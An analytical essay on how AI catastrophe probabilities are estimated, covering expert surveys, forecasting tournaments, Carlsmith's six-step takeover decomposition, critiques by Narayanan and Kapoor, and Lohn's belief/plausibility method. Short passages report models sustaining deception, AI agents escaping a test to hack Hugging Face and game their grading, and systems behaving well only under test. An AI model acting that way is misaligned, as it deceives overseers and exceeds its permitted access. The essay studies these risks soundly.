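Analysts have even less to work with for an AI catastrophe than they had for a reactor meltdown, because there are no close precedents and no agreed list of the ways it could happen. Many people have published probabilities anyway. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from well-known people in the field. They range from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gives 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives 10–25%.

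These figures are hard to compare because the people who gave them were answering different questions. Some meant human extinction, and others meant a permanent loss of control or any lasting ruin of humanity's prospects. Numbers from a study with a fixed question are more informative, and researchers have produced them with surveys, expert panels, forecasting tournaments and decomposition.

### Surveys of AI researchers

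In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom gave four groups of experts a short questionnaire, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The respondents estimated about a one in three chance that superhuman AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, but "bad" can mean something far short of extinction.

The best-known surveys since then come from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered them $50 each and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report what happened when they asked about extinction in several ways. All respondents were meant to get a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply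 than people. They divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Each person also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random:

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
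| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Will future AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are not very consistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the question about control should have received a lower probability than the general one, but its median was twice as high. Each person saw only one of the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause probably raised the estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine. The Stanford interviewers had warned about that error in the 1970s. The question about high-level machine intelligence assumes that the machines exist and counts any extremely bad outcome, so it should have produced a high figure, but it had the lowest mean of the four.

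The 100-year deadline made little difference. Either respondents think nearly all the risk falls within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

The choice of average matters more than any of these changes in wording. On the general question, the median is 5% but the mean is 16%, because a minority gave very high figures and about a quarter of respondents said roughly 20% or more. A journalist could accurately report either number as AI researchers' estimate of the risk.

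The response rate was low enough that if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, the median for the whole field would be zero. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey (2025) that a large bias from nonresponse is unlikely. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

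That is good evidence that worried activists did not produce the figure, but weaker evidence about researchers who stay away because they dislike such surveys. Twelve people explained in 2024 why they had declined, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from the research.

Different groups can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 40–60%, about ten times the researchers' figure, among people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. They were asked a slightly reworded version of the general question and answered by picking a range.

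In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the same question. These answers add little evidence about the risk itself, because language models learn from text written by people, which includes many published estimates of this kind.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated why estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off and thought talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

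The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts. But the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program in Cambridge.

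### A panel of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and revise their answers over several rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. Experts judged only the risks they knew about, out of 24 kinds of AI risk, so each risk had between 34 and 163 judges. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

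The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies take no new precautions. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12%, five risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

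The panel's definition of catastrophe includes harms far smaller than extinction. It requires more than a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people alive), more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. The financial threshold is the easier one to reach. The team first set it at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. An expert could therefore give 20% while thinking mainly of expensive cyberattacks that kill nobody. The panel's 10% and the researchers' 5% are probabilities of different events, so they can't be compared directly.

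Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 figures as if the risks were independent, because they never asked about the risks jointly and catastrophes probably go together. A single AI-designed bioweapon, for instance, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. With enough overlap, the total implied by the actual figures could be as low as the largest of them, about 21%.

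The panel probably leans toward concern. Of the 826 invitations the team could track, 163 led to a completed survey, and other experts volunteered. Experts may also worry most about the risks they work on. The published figures are means, which a few high answers can raise, as they did among the AI researchers.

### The existential risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biology and the rest superforecasters. From June to October they made forecasts, debated them and tried to persuade one another. These were the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction, which the organizers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors:

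| By the end of | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' figure for 2100 was 150 times their figure for 2030. The two groups' figures differed by a factor of 200 for 2030 but only by a factor of eight for 2100. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median for 2100 was 12% and the other group's was 2.13%.

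Individual forecasts differed far more than the medians suggest. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The experts' median of 3% comes from only 29 people. Part of the gap between the groups may reflect who took part. About 42% of the domain experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement regard AI as a leading danger to humanity.

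Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even with rewards for good arguments. The organizers had hoped that debate would bring the two sides together, as it usually should when people share what they know and weigh evidence by Bayes's rule. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because the outcome would not soon embarrass them. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

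The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people it had brought together because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the experts and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

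Across all the participants, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so neither group's record settles whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is closer to the truth about 2100.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also began questioning a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers from May and June 2026. The institute again asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, this time separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if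 it is rapid.

Combining these into a single number requires a probability for each scenario. If they were the only two possibilities and rapid progress had a 25% chance, the overall risk would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If rapid progress had a 75% chance, the overall risk would be 8%.

The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% probability. A reader pointed out that the panel had instead been asked what share of panelists would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best match to reality. Someone who is sure that 30% of panelists will pick the rapid scenario should answer 30%, even if they think it almost certainly won't be the best match. The institute revised its report after the criticism.

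### Percentages and odds

The 2026 panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year, the experts gave 1% or 5%, depending on the speed of progress. The superforecasters thought the smaller disaster more likely than the experts did, although in the 2022 tournament they had thought extinction far less likely. This suggests that much of the dispute is about whether AI accidents can grow large enough to cause extinction.

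The format in which people state a probability can affect their estimate even more than the size of the event does. As part of the tournament project, the institute surveyed college graduates, whose median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

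Either format could mislead respondents. People asked for a percentage may assume the answer is between 1 and 99, while people shown a list of very rare events may lean toward a very small number. Grace argues that the percentage format didn't produce the researchers' 5%, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would write 0% or 1%. She adds that people who have thought a lot about AI's social impact give similar or slightly higher numbers. These are fair points about what the researchers meant, but they don't show which format gives the more accurate answer. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that there is no known good way to elicit very low probabilities. The Stanford analysts and the NRC had earlier run into the same difficulty and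 turned to comparisons and ratios.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Decomposition avoids asking for a tiny number directly. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, split one kind of AI catastrophe into six steps. It was a takeover before 2070 by AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

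| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at an advanced level | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
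| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The structure resembles the chains in the Reactor Safety Study, but every number here is a judgment. The NRC had failure records for many of its pumps and valves. If each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 1.8%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to about 10%. According to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest on AI forecasts, he did not publish how he had changed the individual steps.

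The main objection is that the six factors are not independent. Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to turn out hard or easy, and that two steps in a chain will both happen if it is hard and neither will if it is easy. Each step has a 50% chance, so multiplying them gives 25%. But the true chance that both happen is 50%, because the second is certain once the first has happened. Carlsmith's method allows for this, since each probability is supposed to assume that the earlier steps have happened. This is difficult to do, because people must imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and then judge what happens next. They may give too low a number if they slip back to thinking about the present world, or too high a number if they forget how strongly governments would react.

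The chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as a government or terrorist group using obedient AI to kill people. So even if every step is right, the chain underestimates the total probability of AI catastrophe.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports a test of the method. Its survey asked 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk for the probability of each step, in an adapted version without the 2070 deadline. It also asked them directly for the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Multiplying the average answers to the steps gave 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The direct answers were higher in both cases, as one would expect if people do not fully assume the earlier steps when estimating later ones. However, the sample is small, and the essay acknowledges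 that some questions were ambiguous.

The essay's headline figure, from the same survey, is 1.6%. It comes from a simulation that draws one answer for each of the six steps from the range people gave, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this many times. Most of the products are low, because one skeptical answer is enough to pull a product down. The essay then combines the products on the scale of odds, which gives the many low ones great influence. An ordinary average of the same products would again be about 18.7%.

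The simulation also draws the answer for each step independently, although people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others. Someone who gives 90% at all six steps implies a 53% risk, but random draws will rarely combine six such answers, so the simulation produces too few very high overall estimates.

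## Do the old objections hold against AI catastrophe probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue against basing government policy on AI catastrophe probabilities. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise and think it may help companies. They also largely agree that a unique event can have a probability, so they do not rely on von Mises's old objection. They object to using these probabilities in policy because governments restrict people's freedom and must be able to explain why.

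"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" argues that a forecaster can persuade a skeptic by pointing to similar past events, by deriving the number from a theory both sides trust, or by showing a record of good forecasts. It concludes that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI, and that the people who give estimates probably lean toward high ones. Nuclear regulators and intelligence agencies heard most of these objections decades ago, so their experience is a fair test of how much weight each one deserves.

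### Records and theories

An insurer can estimate accident risk from several sets of past drivers, and the choice might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

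That is a good objection, but it also applies to their own later work, which chooses a reference class by treating AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet. *AI is not normal technology* makes a related point, objecting to the step from "AI's effects arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies".

Nuclear engineers had no record of meltdowns either. Rasmussen's team got around this by splitting a meltdown into failures of pumps, valves and pipes, many of which did have records. We can ask the same of Carlsmith's six steps to an AI takeover:

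| Step | Data that bear on it |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts at an advanced level | Test results, and past forecasts of them |
| They have strong incentives to use it | Sales, spending and adoption |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | Laboratory tests and incidents at AI companies |
| Unsafe systems do over $1 trillion of damage | Small incidents only |
| The damage grows until humanity loses power | None |
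| That loss is an existential catastrophe | None, and the answer is partly a value judgment |

The data on the third step are growing. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cites one study in which models kept up deceptive behavior 85% of the time and another in which they advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe one real incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

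However, good data on the early steps would not settle the total. Even if evidence fixed the product of the first four steps at Carlsmith's 14%, the total would be about 5% if the fifth step has a 40% chance and about 0.05% if it has a 0.4% chance. Nobody has a record that would show which chance is closer to the truth.

Researchers can also estimate the chance of rare disasters by extrapolating from small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, the frequency falls with size in a regular way, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tries this with a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a clear curve, and extending it to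 the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years.

titotal doesn't trust that number, for good reasons. The curve fits attacks over about three powers of ten and has to hold for another seven. Its slope also changed a great deal during the 50 years. The same physics governs small and large asteroids, but a group that could kill everyone would have to differ from every terrorist group so far. AI accidents have the same problem, with far fewer cases to start from.

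Without a record of past cases, forecasters could rely on a tested theory instead. For AI, some analysts have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call such assumptions far weaker than those used to estimate asteroid risk. Even a perfect estimate of the computing power needed would not show whether people could control the resulting AI.

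Intelligence analysts had no tested theory of war either, but Kelly and Peterson found their probabilities fairly realistic. This could be checked because the outcomes were soon known. The *Scorpion* searchers had neither a record nor a theory, but they corrected their map after every failed search. Reactor analysts got almost no feedback, but they had physics and component records. The last steps of an estimate of extinction from AI can't draw on feedback, established theory or records.

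### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about track records rests on a calculation involving two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G gives 1% to anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. The calculation gives the number of forecasts each must make before F has a 95% chance of having the better score.

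They answer that it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that a forecaster's systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

Those figures assume that F and G answer different questions. Most of the gap between their scores then comes from luck, because one of them may get questions that are harder to predict. In a tournament, however, people usually answer the same questions. F and G then give identical answers to 99% of them, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the gap.

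The calculation for the same questions uses natural logarithms. If an event with a true probability p below 0.01 doesn't happen, F scores better than G by about 0.01 − p. If it does happen, F scores worse by ln(0.01/p). Weighting these two results by their probabilities, averaging over all values of p below 0.01, and counting the other 99% of questions as ties gives F an average advantage of 0.01²/4, or 0.000025, per question.

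The variance of that advantage is also about 0.01²/4, so its standard deviation is 0.005. Over N questions, F's expected lead is 0.000025 × N and the standard deviation of the lead is 0.005 × √N. The expected lead is therefore 0.005 × √N standard deviations. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when this equals 1.645, so √N is about 329 and N is about 108,000.

Working out the other cases in the same way, with exact variances instead of orders of magnitude, gives these totals for each forecaster:

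| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 2 billion | about 110,000 |
| Brier | about 2 trillion | about 80,000 |

Most of these 110,000 questions don't help distinguish F from G, because the two disagree on only about 1,100 of them. About five of those 1,100 events should happen, whereas G's answers imply eleven. If the organizers asked only about events this rare, 1,100 questions would be enough, but that is still more than any tournament has asked its forecasters. The Good Judgment Project asked 199 questions in its first two years, and few of them were about such unlikely events.

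Larger exaggerations take fewer forecasts to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who gives 1% to events whose true chance is one in a million. If she makes 300 such forecasts and none of the events happens, her 1% looks too high, because that result would have only a 5% chance if 1% were right. An error by a factor of 10,000 is therefore easy to detect, given 300 such forecasts with known outcomes.

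So the arithmetic is a much smaller obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor claimed. But nobody knows whether someone who does well at forecasting 300 earthquakes, plane crashes and bank failures would also do well at forecasting AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves with the example of a forecaster who is good at calling elections and then predicts that aliens will land within a year. The objection about scoring thus depends on the objection about reference classes. Results from the 2022 existential risk tournament support the scoring objection, since accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

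They also argue that scoring pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, so they say someone with a wide range in mind should report the high end. A footnote corrects this, because the best report is the average of the range. A forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should report about 5%. That is how likely she should think the event is, and it is the right number for deciding what to spend on preventing it, but it comes almost entirely from the more pessimistic of her two theories.

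For extinction itself, the incentive is the opposite. Nobody would be left to penalize a forecast that was too low, so a forecaster who cares only about scores that people will see should say 0%.

The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, so it could score them without waiting for outcomes. This method, called reciprocal scoring, did about as well as ordinary scoring in a test on the effects of Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it may work worse for AI, where there is little evidence to change anyone's forecast. Future participants could start from the published medians and adjust a little, and their growing agreement would look like a gain in knowledge.

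### Who gives the high numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that worried people are overrepresented in every group that gives estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can be a sign of commitment, and many forecasters share that community's concerns.

titotal describes two further ways in which a number can come out too high. Suppose you ask a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. He knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he modestly says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so he is too high by a factor of 700. The other way is imitation. If a respected thinker says 5%, others start from that figure, and 5% becomes the moderate position.

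The evidence for selection is mixed. Many of the tournament's domain experts had attended effective altruism meetings, which supports it. But in Grace's survey, AI researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI had the same 5% median as everyone else. Selection of worried people can't easily explain that, though the friend's modesty could.

Insiders' estimates are no easier to interpret. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10% (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Hubinger has access to evidence that outsiders lack. But his choice to work on the dangers of AI and his employment at a company that profits from building it could bias his estimate in opposite directions, and nobody can say by how much.

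The NRC had a milder version of this problem with its reactor panels, and addressed it by recruiting people with opposing views and publishing each person's reasoning. The same can be done for AI, and the 2023 adversarial collaboration did something similar.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2024 that if any estimates deserved weight, they were the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts'. That advice now looks poor, because the two groups were about equally accurate on the 2022 tournament's early questions.

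### Can a state restrict people on such numbers?

Somebody who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because others can decline the bet. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government does have to justify the estimates behind its policies, because the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their main example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. Companies and researchers who benefit from such models would have to give them up because of an estimate that nobody can justify to them.

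*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, restated the case and added that the rest of a cost-benefit calculation is as uncertain as the probability. Nobody can reliably measure what people would lose if governments restricted AI. The restrictions could also raise the risk, for instance by leaving everyone dependent on a few companies' models, so that a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it.

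The essay also called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, where misalignment means that an AI system causes a disaster against its makers' intentions. A risk is speculative in this sense if it may really be zero and research could show whether it is. The essay's example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements ruled out a collision. But the example shows that a speculative risk can have a useful probability, because the 2% chance was a good reason to keep observing the asteroid.

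In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned policymakers against the "false comfort of prediction". They thought AI's technical progress was easier to predict than its effects on society. They cited as evidence a 2021 essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, which was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) calls a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who would not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. The paper favors resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA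 and paying people to find software flaws.

The history partly supports their argument. Regulators have seldom imposed a costly restriction because of a judgmental probability alone. EPA could not legally use its experts' answers on costs and benefits to set the limit on fine particles. The NRC uses risk figures largely to relax rules that engineers had already written on other grounds. EFSA's pest estimates help officials decide whether to lift an existing ban on plants.

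But the same cases are evidence that a restriction doesn't need a probability that everyone accepts. Teller's committee proposed keeping the public miles away from reactors without knowing how likely an accident was. The burden of proof is on the plant importer and the reactor owner, who must show that their activity is safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable political principle, but societies have often chosen the opposite one for dangerous technologies. A better forecast could not settle which principle to choose for AI.

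### The number nobody writes down

If the evidence can't support a 10% estimate, it can't support a confident 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid giving a figure, but they come close when they discuss Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which suggests a threshold near 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgment about probabilities too.

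They answer that high estimates need more scrutiny because people use them to justify taking away freedom. This explains why they examine only the reasons estimates might be too high, but it doesn't make the low estimates any better founded.

A decision also implies a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a licensing rule would cost $50 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the chance is above 1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that "halve" is another guess and that the rule might make things worse. But someone has to make that guess, and if officials write it down, others can challenge it.

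Some critics would rather drop the numbers and let people say plainly that they are worried. They think experts turn vague fears into exact-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Khan's 15% is a good example. However, when Sherman Kent's colleagues used words instead of numbers, they meant anything from 20% to 80% by "a serious possibility".

Numerical forecasts also let people learn who was right about the events that come before a catastrophe. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. They agree that a catastrophe would almost certainly come after a cyberattack in which AI shuts down a national power grid for a day. The skeptic gives that attack a 1% chance of happening by an agreed date, and the colleague gives it 80%. If it happens, the skeptic must raise the chance of catastrophe to 1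 in 1,000 to stay consistent, while the colleague raises it only to 12.5%. Observers should also trust the colleague more, because the attack was 80 times as likely on the colleague's view as on the skeptic's. If the date passes without an attack, they should shift toward the skeptic by a factor of about five.

The incidents of 2026 show the value of such forecasts. To their credit, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in September that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions to control their systems, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. But they had not put a probability on either belief, so nobody can tell how wrong they were or compare their error with other people's.

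The two camps also read the same incidents differently. Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support the view that AI goes wrong visibly, while the harm is still small. Many people in AI safety see a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Kapoor and Narayanan would put extra money into controlling AI systems from outside, while the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control can be enough without alignment. The CIA's 1969 trial showed where analysts disagreed about evidence by having each one judge how strongly an event pointed to war. Nobody seems to have collected such judgments about the 2026 incidents before they happened.

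Kapoor and Narayanan have not withdrawn the 2024 essay, and *At a glance*, the guide to their writing, still lists it among their foundational work. But they now say that AI may soon make widespread cyberattacks possible and that, although nobody can be certain, the evidence is strong enough to warrant urgent action. Their call for action relies on a judgmental probability that they do not state.

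### Belief and plausibility

Lohn wants experts to keep giving numbers but to give more than one, because a single probability hides how much the expert doesn't know. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You can be sure of a star on only one side in six, so the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this the belief. Four sides might have a star, since only two are known to be blank, so the plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. Someone asked for a single probability would probably say 1/3, since one of the three sides they saw has a star.

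Belief in an event and belief in its opposite don't have to add up to one. Suppose a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses a man of murder. The accusation gives 80% support to his guilt, but the other 20% isn't evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. The belief is the first number, and the plausibility is the first plus the third. To turn the three into a probability, Lohn divides the evidence for by the sum of the evidence for and against, which leaves ignorance out. Another way is to split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes. The results can differ greatly:

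| For, against, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's probability | Ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 | 0.4995 |

An expert with either of the first two triplets would say "25%". The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks chance will decide, with odds of three to one against a catastrophe. The second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn uses the last two triplets to show how skeptics at 0.1% and worried people at 25% could have the same evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown.

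A Bayesian would answer that ordinary probabilities can already express this difference. AI development might be like a lottery with a 1 in 4 chance of disaster, whose result no research could help predict. Or there might be a 1 in 4 chance that the technology is certain to end in disaster and a 3 in 4 chance that it is safe, and research could show which. The probability of disaster is 25% in both cases, so someone who must decide today should treat them alike. Someone who can wait should pay for research only in the second case, just as a survey is worth paying for only if it might change the decision to drill.

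The Bayesian can also object to the 0.25 in the second row, because it compares 0.001 with 0.003 and ignores the other 99.6%. If the evidence against a catastrophe dropped from 0.003 to 0.001, the probability would jump to 50%, although the expert would know almost as little as before. Splitting the 99.6% evenly is no better, because it uses the flat prior that Fisher attacked. Someone equally ignorant about an alien landing would have to give it about 50% too. A Bayesian would divide the 99.6% according to a prior belief and have to defend that belief. With a prior of 1%, the second triplet gives about 1.1%.

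Combining experts' estimates causes further trouble. Suppose one expert says 15% and another says 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, one common rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%, both lower than either expert's figure. Lohn concedes that the method can produce strange results and doesn't claim that it is more accurate than probability.

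Lohn's practical advice is better than the mathematics. Lohn suggests that officials keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. American intelligence agencies already do something similar when they report confidence separately from likelihood. An official who hears "25%, but I have almost no evidence either way" knows that more research may be worth more than an immediate ban.

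### Old barriers and new ones

Some of these barriers are no higher for AI than they were for reactors or wars, while others are higher or did not exist before:

| Barrier | Earlier cases | AI catastrophe | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree enormously | Failure of a reactor's shutdown system: 1 in 1,000 or under 1 in 400 trillion | Under 0.01% to 99.9% | Same |
| Figures look too exact | Intelligence percentages in 1976 | Medians such as 0.38% | Same |
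| The event has no record | Meltdowns, but many components had records | Records cover only the early steps | Worse |
| Outcomes come too late | Decades for meltdowns | Nobody could score a forecast if extinction happened | Worse |
| Experts have a stake | Some reactor engineers | Many of the people with inside knowledge | Worse |
| The risk depends on precautions | Plants with known safety equipment | No agreed baseline | Worse |
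| Components keep changing | The same kinds of pump served for years | New models within months | New |
| Tests may mislead | A pump can't tell a test from an emergency | A system may behave well only while people test it | New |

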